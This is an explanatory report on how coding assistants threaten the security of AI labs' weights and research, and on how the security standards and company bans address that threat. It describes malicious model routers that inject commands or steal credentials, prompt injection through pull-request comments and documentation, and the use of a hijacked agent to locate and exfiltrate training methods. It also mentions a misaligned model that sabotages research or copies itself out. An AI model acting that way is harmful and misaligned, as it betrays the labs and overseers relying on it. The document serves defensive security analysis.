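A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center accidentally received other people's coding-assistant traffic on a decoy server. Ullrich (2026) explains in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* that the server appeared to offer a few ordinary open-weight models. Somebody found it and apparently advertised it to customers as a source of much better models, and the customers' software began requesting models it had never offered. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) reports that the data from one real coding session included the conversation history, lists of files, the working folders and a list of the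 tools the agent could use. The decoy sent back no commands, but a criminal running the server could have.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers, which are services that relay requests to several model providers. Nine inserted malicious code into the replies, and 17 used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. The researchers also ran poorly secured decoys, which exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, Codex was already set to carry out commands without asking.

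According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), an agent cannot tell whether a router has returned the provider's exact reply or a substitute, and it will run an altered command with the developer's own permissions.

No patch exists, because the client is working as designed. Security Arsenal recommends that organisations keep an allowlist of approved model addresses, enforce it on outgoing traffic and send all requests through an internal gateway. A cluster that blocks unknown destinations by default would block the first connection to a fake endpoint. Laptops and loosely managed university machines are more exposed.

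An attacker who controls the model endpoint can collect code and credentials by recording the conversation. By also sending commands, the attacker can have the agent read and return any file the researcher can open. This method would be far too slow for stealing the weights of a frontier model, but it could work for a small one.

### What an assistant adds to ordinary risks

A sceptical engineer could reply that most of these risks are not new, and for Amazon Q and Nx that is largely right. Attackers planted code in packages and editor extensions long before coding agents existed, and a malicious test file is also dangerous when a person runs it. Banning assistants would not have stopped the Nx script from collecting login keys, because it could do that without one. A cluster needs controls on packages and extensions whether or not it allows assistants.

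The reply is much weaker for prompt injection. A comment in a pull request is only text to an ordinary editor, but CamoLeak worked because Copilot could treat that text as a command. Documentation poses the same problem. Alon Hertz, a researcher quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), warns that agents accept vendors' documentation as true and that the people supervising them don't question it either. A careful developer might hesitate before installing an unfamiliar package from a web page, but an agent can install it in seconds during a task that nobody is watching closely.

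An assistant also makes theft harder to notice. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the Nx malware to older attacks that misuse trusted programs already on the victim's machine. An assistant suits this purpose unusually well because it normally reads many files and sends text to an outside address. If the model were hosted inside the cluster, the assistant would not need to send text outside, but the model could still follow planted instructions and might carry material between compartments.

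An assistant may differ most from conventional malware in how well it can search for algorithmic insights. Conventional malware finds keys and wallets by their predictable names and formats. A new training method has no predictable name or format, and it may be spread over a few files among thousands. A thief who controls an assistant can ask in plain English for the change that improved the last training run, and the assistant can search the code, logs and commit history for it.

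## What do security standards say about assistants near model weights?

Guidance on securing AI models has only recently begun to address coding assistants. RAND's 2024 report, which introduced the five security levels, contains many measures that would restrict an agent, but assistants do not appear in its benchmark tables. A later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly prohibits outside assistants at level 4. The draft SL5 standard goes further and cuts the whole research network off from the internet, so any assistant there has to use a model running inside the network.

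### RAND's measures for model weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed minimum measures for each security level. It considered five settings where an organisation has to protect weights, including research. Research mainly meant work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), rather than experiments on small ones.

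The RAND report probably doesn't discuss assistants because of its scope. RAND studied the theft of weights and left the confidentiality of source code, training data and model architecture to others, so the study didn't cover the main risk of an assistant in ordinary use, which is leaking source code. RAND did list prompt injection as a way for an attacker to run code.

Several of the measures still matter for an agent that works under a researcher's account. At SL1, the lowest level, employees should keep sensitive information on the organisation's own devices, networks and cloud servers. This measure is listed under weight storage, so it may apply only to weights. An organisation that also counted its training code as sensitive would have to rule out outside assistants at SL1.

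At SL2, weights stay on servers with built-in access control, and nobody may copy them to an ordinary file system. This rule is hard to reconcile with a cluster like Meta's, where checkpoints and home directories shared one file system. If an organisation follows the rule, an agent that searches a researcher's files should find no weights.

SL2 also requires the user to confirm each "sensitive interaction" with a hardware security key, or at least to confirm again after a short period, such as 60 seconds. Sensitive interactions include reading the weights and touching any code that can access them. A training script that loads a checkpoint is such code, so an agent that edits the script would presumably trigger the rule. Somebody would then have to be present to keep confirming with the key, which removes much of the benefit of leaving the agent to work alone. An organisation could give agents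 separate credentials instead, but the benchmark does not provide for this.

The provider of an outside assistant is also a supplier. At SL2, RAND asks the security team to review every new supplier, and at SL3 it expects supply-chain security to match the organisation's own. A small firm that relays requests to several models may be less likely to meet the SL3 standard than another frontier lab.

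At SL3, people can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. That software should offer simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible. An agent that can run any shell command is almost the opposite of such software. It could still help a researcher write requests to the software, provided it had no other path to the weights.

Another SL3 measure limits the number of queries a user can make to a protected model with one set of credentials, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct parts of the model from its answers. A lab that used its own protected model as a coding assistant could reach this limit quickly, since a single task can require hundreds of queries.

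SL4 adds hardware limits on output rate, specialised hardware for every external interface and a strict allowlist of applications. SL5 requires the weights to stay on a completely isolated network, except in production use. For example, RAND says staff may not connect an external device to this network even to debug a critical production problem. The same isolation would rule out an outside assistant.

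The experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow people down. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others considered ineffective and harmful to that work.

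Agents make the dispute about numbers harder to resolve, because the experts were counting people. If 30 researchers have access and each runs five agents under their own account, 150 programs also have access, and any of them could follow an instruction planted in a file.

### The level-4 rule against outside assistants

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this framework from weights to algorithmic insights. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, half in person and half through worksheets. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature. The experts rated how feasible each attack was and how well the defences would work, and the researchers compared these ratings to find levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong.

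Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership, so the study is better evidence about attacks than about how much a rule would burden researchers. The workshop also took place a year before the JetBrains survey found that most professional developers used coding agents.

The study lists 44 attack routes, one of which is leakage through autocomplete and code assistants. The concern is a leak inside the organisation. An assistant that can search every repository may show a researcher code from a compartment the researcher is not allowed to open. An attacker who takes over the researcher's account could see the same code.

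Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain compartments with a fictional company where Dr. Chen, a member of the data team, needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, a colleague with access writes a summary that answers the question without revealing the recipe, and a monitoring system records the transfer. An assistant with access to the whole codebase could undo this protection, even if its model ran inside the cluster, because Dr. Chen could ask it for the recipe.

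The first three levels contain no ban on outside assistants, but some of their measures limit how people can use them:

- Level 2 prohibits sending sensitive insights through uncontrolled channels, such as personal email. It also requires a review before anyone trains a model on highly sensitive material, and the model must stay within the same security boundary. A researcher who used a personal assistant account with training switched on would probably break both rules.
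- Level 3 requires a central allowlist of outside websites and software that watches for insights leaving the network. An approved assistant could still be acceptable if the organisation inspected what it sent.
- Level 3 also asks researchers to download unfamiliar code in an environment separate from their sensitive files. This would give some protection against the poisoned repositories that Zhu and colleagues tested, because an agent working there would have no insights to steal.

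The explicit rule appears at level 4, under the title "Disallowance of nonlocal AI code assistants". Developers who work with sensitive insights may not use "external cloud AI-coding assistants that require communication with third-party vendors". The one-sentence entry leaves some common arrangements unclear.

With a private cloud endpoint, a lab reaches an outside model through its own account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The wording seems to ban this, because the cloud company is a third party and its servers are external. But a lab that rents its cluster from the same company already trusts it with code and perhaps weights, so the ban would prevent much less additional exposure there than at a lab that owns its machines.

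Another unclear case is a lab's own model running on rented servers. The rule's title could exclude it because the model is not local, but the text suggests it is allowed because the lab isn't using anyone else's assistant. The second reading is more plausible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the rule among their supply-chain measures, next to inventories of software components, which suggests that they were worried about dependence on an outside vendor. The rented servers would still have to meet the other level-4 measures, one of which physically isolates production systems that run highly sensitive work from the public internet.

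A lab might also connect a vendor's client, such as Claude Code or Codex, to a model inside the cluster. This probably satisfies the rule if the client still works when telemetry and web checks are switched off, because it then does not *require* contact with the vendor.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies to the developer or to the work. Suppose someone spends the morning on a secret training method and the afternoon on an open-source tool. If the rule applies to the developer, that person can't use an outside assistant all day. If it applies to the work, they could use one in the afternoon, but this would depend on keeping the two sets of files apart and on the agent never opening the secret ones.

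A more important limit is that the rule is on the scale for insights, not the one for weights. An organisation at level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights would be preparing to protect its weights from foreign intelligence agencies, yet neither benchmark would explicitly exclude outside assistants. The organisation would have to rely on isolating the weights themselves.

The experts generally agreed about levels 1 and 2, but measures that would greatly disrupt productivity, collaboration or culture were very controversial. The two sides generally did not dispute the disruption or the need for security, but they differed over whether the benefit was worth the disruption in a particular organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this split for disruptive measures in general and do not report how the experts divided on the assistant rule. The rule's place at level 4 is therefore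 weak evidence that a ban is worthwhile there and unnecessary at level 3.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect AI models to design experiments, write the code and run it. The draft has no rule that names coding assistants, but its network rules determine where an assistant can run and what it can access.

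The design has two parts. The outer part, called the SL5 network, supports model development and can link several sites through encrypted connections. The inner part consists of weight enclaves, which hold the systems that need direct access to protected weights. These include systems for training, fine-tuning and running the models, and for studying their internal workings.

The draft prohibits external network connections for the entire SL5 network, which rules out every assistant that calls an outside model, even through a logged gateway. A researcher could not properly avoid the rule by going to an ordinary office and describing the problem to an outside assistant there. The draft also protects research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models, so the description itself might be protected.

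The draft also covers incoming data, all of which first goes to a separate staging area. Automated systems screen it there for hostile content, and people review at least a sample of what those systems flag. An agent on this network could not open a web page or install a package from the internet by itself. An open-weight model downloaded for use as the lab's assistant would presumably have to go through staging too. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Some prompt injections could therefore still reach an agent inside the network.

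People and agents may not code interactively in an enclave. They must prepare their code elsewhere, and it must then pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, which shows that an authorised party approved exactly that version.

This would break the debugging loop from the earlier example. If the job ran in an enclave, the agent could suggest a fix from the outer network, but any new code would need testing and signing before the job could use it. The draft does not specify whether a changed number in a settings file counts as new code. A lab would need to decide, since much of the daily work on a training run is making such changes.

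The AI chips in an enclave must themselves check signatures and refuse unsigned code. This applies even to the small operations that make up a larger computation, because an attacker might otherwise combine individually harmless operations to carry data out. Thiergart and colleagues say that current systems have no mechanism to prevent such combinations. Signature checks would stop an agent from running its own program beside the weights, but they would not by themselves make every use of approved programs safe.

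Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the rate of outbound traffic, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft does not set a figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. The method assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, so a small protected model would need other controls.

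The cap affects an assistant only when its model runs inside the enclave, because each answer then counts against the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. They also suggest having the protected model send out a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the outer network could carry out. The researcher would in effect have two assistants, a stronger one that plans and a weaker one that writes and runs the code.

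Models may write and run experiments that have not had a full human review, but only in the outer network, outside the enclaves, on confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. This gives agents considerable freedom as long as they have no direct access to protected weights. An agent could train a small new model this way, but fine-tuning a protected model or examining its internals would have to happen in an enclave with tested and signed code.

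An assistant could be used under these rules. The draft permits API access across an enclave's boundary, so a protected model could answer requests from clients in the outer network. It also allows lower-risk models to run outside the enclaves, and an open-weight model would be an obvious choice. Using one would avoid the enclave's traffic cap and keep the protected model out of everyday coding, but the assistant might be weaker.

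The draft mentions that a misaligned model, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab's systems. It contains no measures specific to this danger, although many of its defences against state attackers would help. Later versions will probably address the danger more directly, but the omission is significant for a lab that uses its most capable model as its coding assistant.

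### What each level allows

The table applies to organisations that aim for the same security level for their weights and their insights. "Stated" means a document contains the rule or the answer follows directly from it. "Inferred" means the answer is an interpretation of more general measures.

| Level | Assistant with an outside model | Assistant with a model inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed if the organisation does not treat the code as sensitive (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
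| 2 | Allowed after a review of the supplier, but not through personal accounts (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
| 3 | Allowed for code if the organisation approves the address and monitors the traffic; no free access to weights (inferred) | Allowed, with the same limit on access to weights (inferred) |
| 4 | Banned for developers working with sensitive insights (stated) | Allowed if it respects compartments (inferred) |
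| 5, outer network | Banned (stated) | Allowed (inferred); AI-run experiments only on confined machines (stated) |
| 5, weight enclave | Banned (stated) | No interactive coding (stated); a model there may answer requests from the outer network (inferred from the permission for API access) |

Almost all the firm guidance on outside assistants is for levels 4 and 5. Below those levels, the documents largely leave the decision to each organisation. If Thiergart's guess was right, most frontier labs were still below level 4 in 2025.

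### Voluntary standards and company promises

None of these documents is law. Like RAND's levels, the scale for insights is only a benchmark, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using it as a compliance checklist. The SL5 draft comes from a non-profit task force and builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This makes the draft easier to adopt for organisations that already use the catalogue, but does not oblige AI companies to follow the draft. A company could still make any of these rules binding on its staff or suppliers through policies and contracts.

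AI companies have also made voluntary commitments. In 2024 RAND cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, as examples of policies that match safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. Such policies often define their levels by the attackers the company should be able to keep out. RAND found that the policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its own levels as a rough blueprint. A company that promises to stop a certain kind of attacker decides for itself whether this requires banning outside assistants.

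OpenAI has been more specific about egress in its 2024 and 2026 accounts of its research clusters. These accounts are useful evidence of what OpenAI was doing at the time, but weaker than a commitment to keep doing it.

The companies' security staff also helped shape the strictest of the three documents. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former chief at Google DeepMind for their contributions. They add that being listed does not necessarily mean a person endorses everything in the draft. Nor does it commit any of the three companies to adopting the draft.

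## Which AI companies restrict outside assistants, and why?

At least four large AI developers (Google, Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba) restrict their employees' use of rival coding assistants. OpenAI blocks internet access from its internal systems by default, which can have a similar effect. Most public information about these rules comes from leaked memos and anonymous employees, so the general picture is more reliable than the details. No reported rule bars all employees from all outside models, and Google and ByteDance make exceptions for some teams that build their AI models.

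### Google and the DeepMind exception

Google bars most employees from rival tools such as Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns, according to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg article from April. One former employee said staff could request an exception if they showed a business need. Three former employees said some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, used Claude Code, including teams working on Gemini, Google's main model.

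In January, Google's policy allowed Claude Code only for open-source projects, according to Storyboard18's *One year of Google’s work done in an hour by Claude Code* (2026). Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, tested the tool on a problem her team had worked on for a year. To avoid revealing Google's code, she gave it a three-paragraph description that used only public ideas. Within an hour, it built a simple working version that closely matched the Google team's design.

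The DeepMind exception is surprising if secrecy is the main reason for the ban, because the Gemini teams know some of Google's most valuable methods. Google sells access to Claude through its own cloud, which may explain the exception. If DeepMind connects that way, its code may stay on servers that Google controls. Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which may make both companies more comfortable with the arrangement.

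The exception caused resentment. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026), a newsletter summary of Business Insider's reporting, describes a proposal to treat everyone equally by taking Claude away from DeepMind too. DeepMind objected, and several engineers reportedly threatened to leave. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Bloomberg's description of engineers who preferred Claude Code to Google's own tools.

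Google also wants its staff to use those tools. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* quotes a memo in which Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged the company to catch up in coding. Brin required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. Google tracks the use of its internal coding tool, Jetski, and ranks teams by how much they use it.

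### Meta and accidental distillation

In June 2026 The Information reported that Meta's internal guidelines strictly limited how engineers in its applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and Codex. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output might get into Meta's training data, and warned of "serious escalations with partner companies".

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it can happen by accident. Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to write a programming exercise with a sample solution, to test Meta's own assistant, MetaCode. The engineer saves both in a shared repository. Months later, a colleague collects examples from that repository to train the next version of MetaCode, which then learns from Claude's solution.

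The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* reports that Meta's engineers may not use output from outside AI coding tools to create test tasks or for code analysis, and that people must still review the work. Meta did not dispute the reported limits in its reply, which said it has clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools.

Some coverage made Meta's rules sound stricter than they are. The headline of *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, says that Meta strictly forbids its engineers to use Claude and Codex, but the article describes limits and a pause on some high-risk tasks. It dates the rules to May 2026 and attributes them partly to fear of leaking Meta's secrets, a motive that the accounts closer to the leaked documents do not mention.

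Cost is one reason Meta wants to replace the tools altogether, although CBINEWS says it had nothing to do with the rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reports that Meta was preparing budgets and limits for employees' AI use that same month. Meta also needs its engineers to use MetaCode so that its models can improve. Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that a vice president asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week for this purpose.

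### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restricts outside assistants based on how sensitive the files are. From November 2026 it blocked outside AI tools from all code repositories and internal documents that it classifies as L4 (its own label, unrelated to RAND's levels), according to *消息称字节将大面积限制员工使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Employees can no longer connect AI accounts they bought themselves to this material.

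The rule exempts some uses by Seed, the team that develops ByteDance's models, according to *字节跳动据悉限制使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026) on the financial site 东方财富网. Employees could also still use personal accounts for public work information and in their private lives, a person familiar with the rule told reporters, according to 每经网's *字节跳动限制外部AI工具访问内部资料？* (2026).

Hong Dingkun, a technology vice-president at ByteDance, defended the rule on the company's internal network. Hong wrote that a leak of anything classified L3 or above would have very serious consequences. Hong also denied that the company was trying to force staff onto its own products, arguing that forcing people works badly. The mention of L3 is slightly odd, because the reported block covers only L4. L3 files may already have had other protection, or ByteDance may have judged that extending the block to them was not worth the disruption.

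The denial is plausible for this rule, but ByteDance has promoted its own products alongside security limits before. TechNode's *ByteDance issues internal OpenClaw security rules, launches ByteClaw* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's security team told staff not to deploy agents such as OpenClaw in core production environments and to prefer approved tools such as ByteClaw, an in-house service. The team's concerns included prompt injection and malicious plugins. BestHub's *Why Another Tech Giant Is Banning the Cursor AI Coding Tool*, a weaker source, reports that in 2025 ByteDance phased out Cursor and Windsurf, another code editor with an assistant, while promoting its own assistant, Trae.

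Alibaba's ban on Claude Code arose from distrust of the client software. In July 2026 the company told employees to stop using Claude Code at work and to use Alibaba's own platform, Qoder, according to one person quoted in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters story. Days earlier, developers had found that Claude Code checked details such as the computer's time zone and proxy settings, and added subtle markers to the prompts it sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee said this was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation.

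In June, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's abilities in the largest such attack it knew of, so Alibaba had commercial and political reasons to drop the tool as well. But the markers are a practical problem for any security team, because a reviewer who approves a client after reading its documentation may miss a feature the supplier has not described, and an update can add such a feature at any time.

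### OpenAI's closed research systems

In July 2025 OpenAI was tightening its internal security, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company. Internal systems had no internet access unless somebody approved it, and parts of the infrastructure had no outside connection. Under a practice called tenting, only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. One person recalled that at first people had access to either everything or nothing.

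OpenAI had already described blocking by default in its research environment a year earlier. Fear of corporate espionage reportedly prompted the wider effort, which OpenAI sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Closing a research network would help prevent the theft of weights, code and unpublished methods, but it would not stop competitors from training on ChatGPT's outputs, because anyone can collect those from the public chatbot.

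None of these measures specifically concerns coding assistants. Within weeks of the report, Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code. They may have used it on machines outside the closed systems or through an approved connection. Either way, OpenAI's default block was evidently not a company-wide ban on rival assistants.

### Matching motives to rules

Four reasons recur in these cases: secrecy, fear of training on a rival's outputs, contract terms, and a wish to promote the company's own product. The table shows how well the reports support each one.

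| Company | Secrecy | Training on a rival's outputs | Contract terms | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reported reason | Not reported | Not reported | Likely second motive |
| Meta | Suggested by CBINEWS only | Main reported reason | Reported, as a result of distillation | A reason to replace the tools, as is cost |
| ByteDance | Stated reason | Separate ban since 2023 | Not reported | Denied by Hong |
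| Alibaba | Likely, after the discovery of hidden markers | Not reported | Possible, since Anthropic restricts use in China | Likely; staff must use Qoder |
| OpenAI | Reported reason | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

A company may not give its real reason for a rule, so the rule's content is also useful evidence of its motive. A company worried about secrecy would restrict tools by how sensitive the material is, no matter which outside company runs the model. ByteDance's rule does this, and so did Google's exception for open-source projects, whose code is public. A company that mainly wanted to promote its own product would have little reason to allow rival tools for public material. Meta's reported rules concern how engineers use the output, which fits its stated fear of distillation.

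The solution also depends on the company's motive. A company that only wants to keep its code secret can run a model on its own servers. This would not solve Meta's problem, because Claude's answers could enter the training data wherever Claude ran. ByteDance applies the same reasoning to open-weight models. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese account, based on anonymous sources, in which some researchers at Seed proposed learning only from open-weight models on ByteDance's own servers. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly rejected the idea and accepted falling behind for a time because he wanted Seed to develop its own frontier models without copying competitors.

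People close to ByteDance disagree about the reason for that ban. Some told The Information that it was partly about TikTok's difficult relations with the US government, but in the Chinese account TikTok was hardly a factor. The timing gives the Chinese account some support, because ByteDance prohibited text generated by OpenAI's GPT in its training data in 2023, well before distillation became a dispute between the US and China.

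Google may face the same problem as Meta, although no report gives it as a reason for Google's ban. According to The Decoder, Google increasingly relies on internal models trained on its own codebase. If engineers add code written by Claude to that codebase, a later Google model could learn from it. A lab that allows outside assistants and trains on its own code would need to record which tool wrote each file.

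### Terms against competing models

Suppliers' contracts also limit how AI developers can use assistants. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that the terms also forbid reverse engineering. The Decoder's article on Meta notes that OpenAI's and Google's terms ban using outputs to build competing systems.

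Such terms clearly forbid distillation without permission. It is less clear whether they forbid ordinary programming help. In the earlier example, the agent fixed a memory error by changing a single number, and the new model would learn nothing from Claude's text. But if the group was training a model to sell in competition with Claude, then at least on a literal reading, it was using Anthropic's service to build a competing product.

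Under this reading, almost any work on a rival's training cluster would break Anthropic's terms, though work on its payroll software probably would not. A university group that trains a small model for a paper would be hard to call a competitor, but a start-up from that group might be one. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so what Meta or Google DeepMind may do cannot be determined from the standard terms alone.

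Anthropic has treated testing more leniently than development. When it cut off OpenAI's access to its models in 2025, it said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice. A safety team can therefore have a reason to call a rival's model even when its colleagues are not allowed to write code with that model. The team would need to check that its contract includes this exception, because Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

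### When the supplier withdraws the model

Anthropic's first well-known cut-off came in June 2025, when it withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. The move followed reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited limited computing capacity but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Windsurf restored direct access for paying users some weeks later.

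Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that August. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety tests. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code before GPT-5 launched, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*). OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's models.

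In January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also lost access to Claude when the models stopped responding in Cursor. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy for all its major competitors. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*, Wu expected productivity to fall but thought the cut-off would push xAI to develop its own coding models.

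xAI may have given Anthropic good reason to act. It had spent months training its coding model directly on Claude's outputs, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which cites The Information. This is a single report, but Musk admitted in court that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models in a similar way.

OpenAI cited that admission as one reason for its own withdrawal from Cursor. Shah and Kalia report for Reuters that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. The company proposed to end access on 12 November, the latest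 date it could choose, and would not supply Cursor with future models in the meantime.

After the withdrawal, developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). But those requests still pass through Cursor's servers. An AI developer that chose Cursor as a neutral intermediary may now be sending its code through a company whose owner trains competing models. A supplier's security review should cover what happens to the code, and to the right to cancel, if someone buys the supplier.

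### What dependence on a rival means

A lab that relies on a rival's assistant can lose it with little warning. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, and xAI's engineers learned they had lost access when a request failed, whereas OpenAI offered Cursor about eleven weeks under a negotiated contract. A lab that gets access through an intermediary is in a weaker position because it may have no contract with the company that runs the model.

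Companies can also lose some or all of their access to an outside model without breaching its terms. Google has capped Meta's use of Gemini for coding and chatbots because Google lacks capacity, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026). Sherwood News reports that days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, Anthropic disabled it and the related Mythos 5 for all users because a US order had barred foreign nationals from using them.

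Meta needs the best available assistants to develop MetaCode quickly, but those assistants belong to the companies it wants to stop paying, and those companies' terms limit how Meta can use them for that work. Any lab that wants to build its own assistant faces the same conflict.

A supplier can also come to depend on a company it has restricted. By early May, about four months after cutting off xAI, Anthropic had agreed to rent the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, found the deal ironic because the two companies make competing models. The deal suggests that suppliers enforce their terms partly according to their commercial interests at the time, so a lab should not assume that a rival will keep tolerating its use of the rival's assistant.

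### How well bans hold

The evidence on evasion comes from individual cases, which show how people get around a ban but not how often. In the clearest case, xAI's engineers kept using Claude after January through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had blocked the company, but it could not easily recognise an xAI employee who signed up as a private customer.

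This case is weaker evidence about employer bans. xAI reportedly wanted Claude's outputs for training, so the engineers may have had their managers' approval. An employer also has more control over its staff and network than a supplier has over a stranger's account.

A distinction between individuals and companies also appears in China, where Anthropic restricts the use of Claude. Developers there route their traffic through servers they set up in the United States, according to a Reuters source cited by People Matters. The source thought restrictions were easier to enforce on companies, which worry more about legal compliance. Alibaba's ban is consistent with both points, since the company would have had little to ban if its employees had not been using Claude Code despite the restrictions.

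ByteDance's focus on personal accounts suggests that employees had been connecting them to internal files, or at least that the company thought they might. It responded by blocking access at the repositories and documents. This is stronger than a written rule because it does not rely on each employee to remember and obey the policy. Many respondents to Stack Overflow's 2024 poll were not sure whether their employer had an AI policy, so some people probably break such rules without realising it.

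A technical block still has to recognise the tool. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, falsely identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so that its users could pay the cheaper subscription price. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic tightened its checks in January 2026 and that its filters then wrongly banned some legitimate users. An employer that identifies assistants only by the name in their requests could also miss disguised tools and block legitimate users. A research cluster's allowlist is more reliable, since a personal account is useless without a connection to the provider.

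Bans on training with a rival's outputs are harder to check because the text may reach a developer long after somebody generated it. In 2023 ByteDance sampled its own models' outputs and measured how closely they resembled GPT's answers, partly to find out whether its data labelers had secretly used GPT. Such a test can reveal heavy use but would be less likely to catch a few hundred lines of code. Similar wording can also have innocent causes, such as training on the same public web pages.

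Even a well-enforced block covers only the files and networks it controls. A researcher can still use a private account on a laptop at home and describe the problem from memory. Dogan's experiment at Google shows how useful a three-paragraph description can be, although hers contained nothing secret. A less careful researcher could reveal the central idea of a new training method in a description that short.

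## How much does research slow down without an outside assistant?

Researchers are more likely to get around a ban if it makes their work much slower. The size of the slowdown depends on which assistants they can still use. If they lose every assistant, it is the difference between working with AI and working without it. If they can still use a model hosted inside the cluster, it is only the difference between that model and the best outside one. Most studies compare working with and without AI, and their estimates range from a small gain for people without it to a loss of more than half their output. The evidence comparing internal and outside models is mainly engineers' opinions.

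### METR's two trials

In the best-known randomised trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

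Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the slowdown came partly from how well the developers already knew their code and from the size of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines. A researcher maintaining an old training codebase works in similar conditions, but one writing a script for a new experiment does not. The tools also date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

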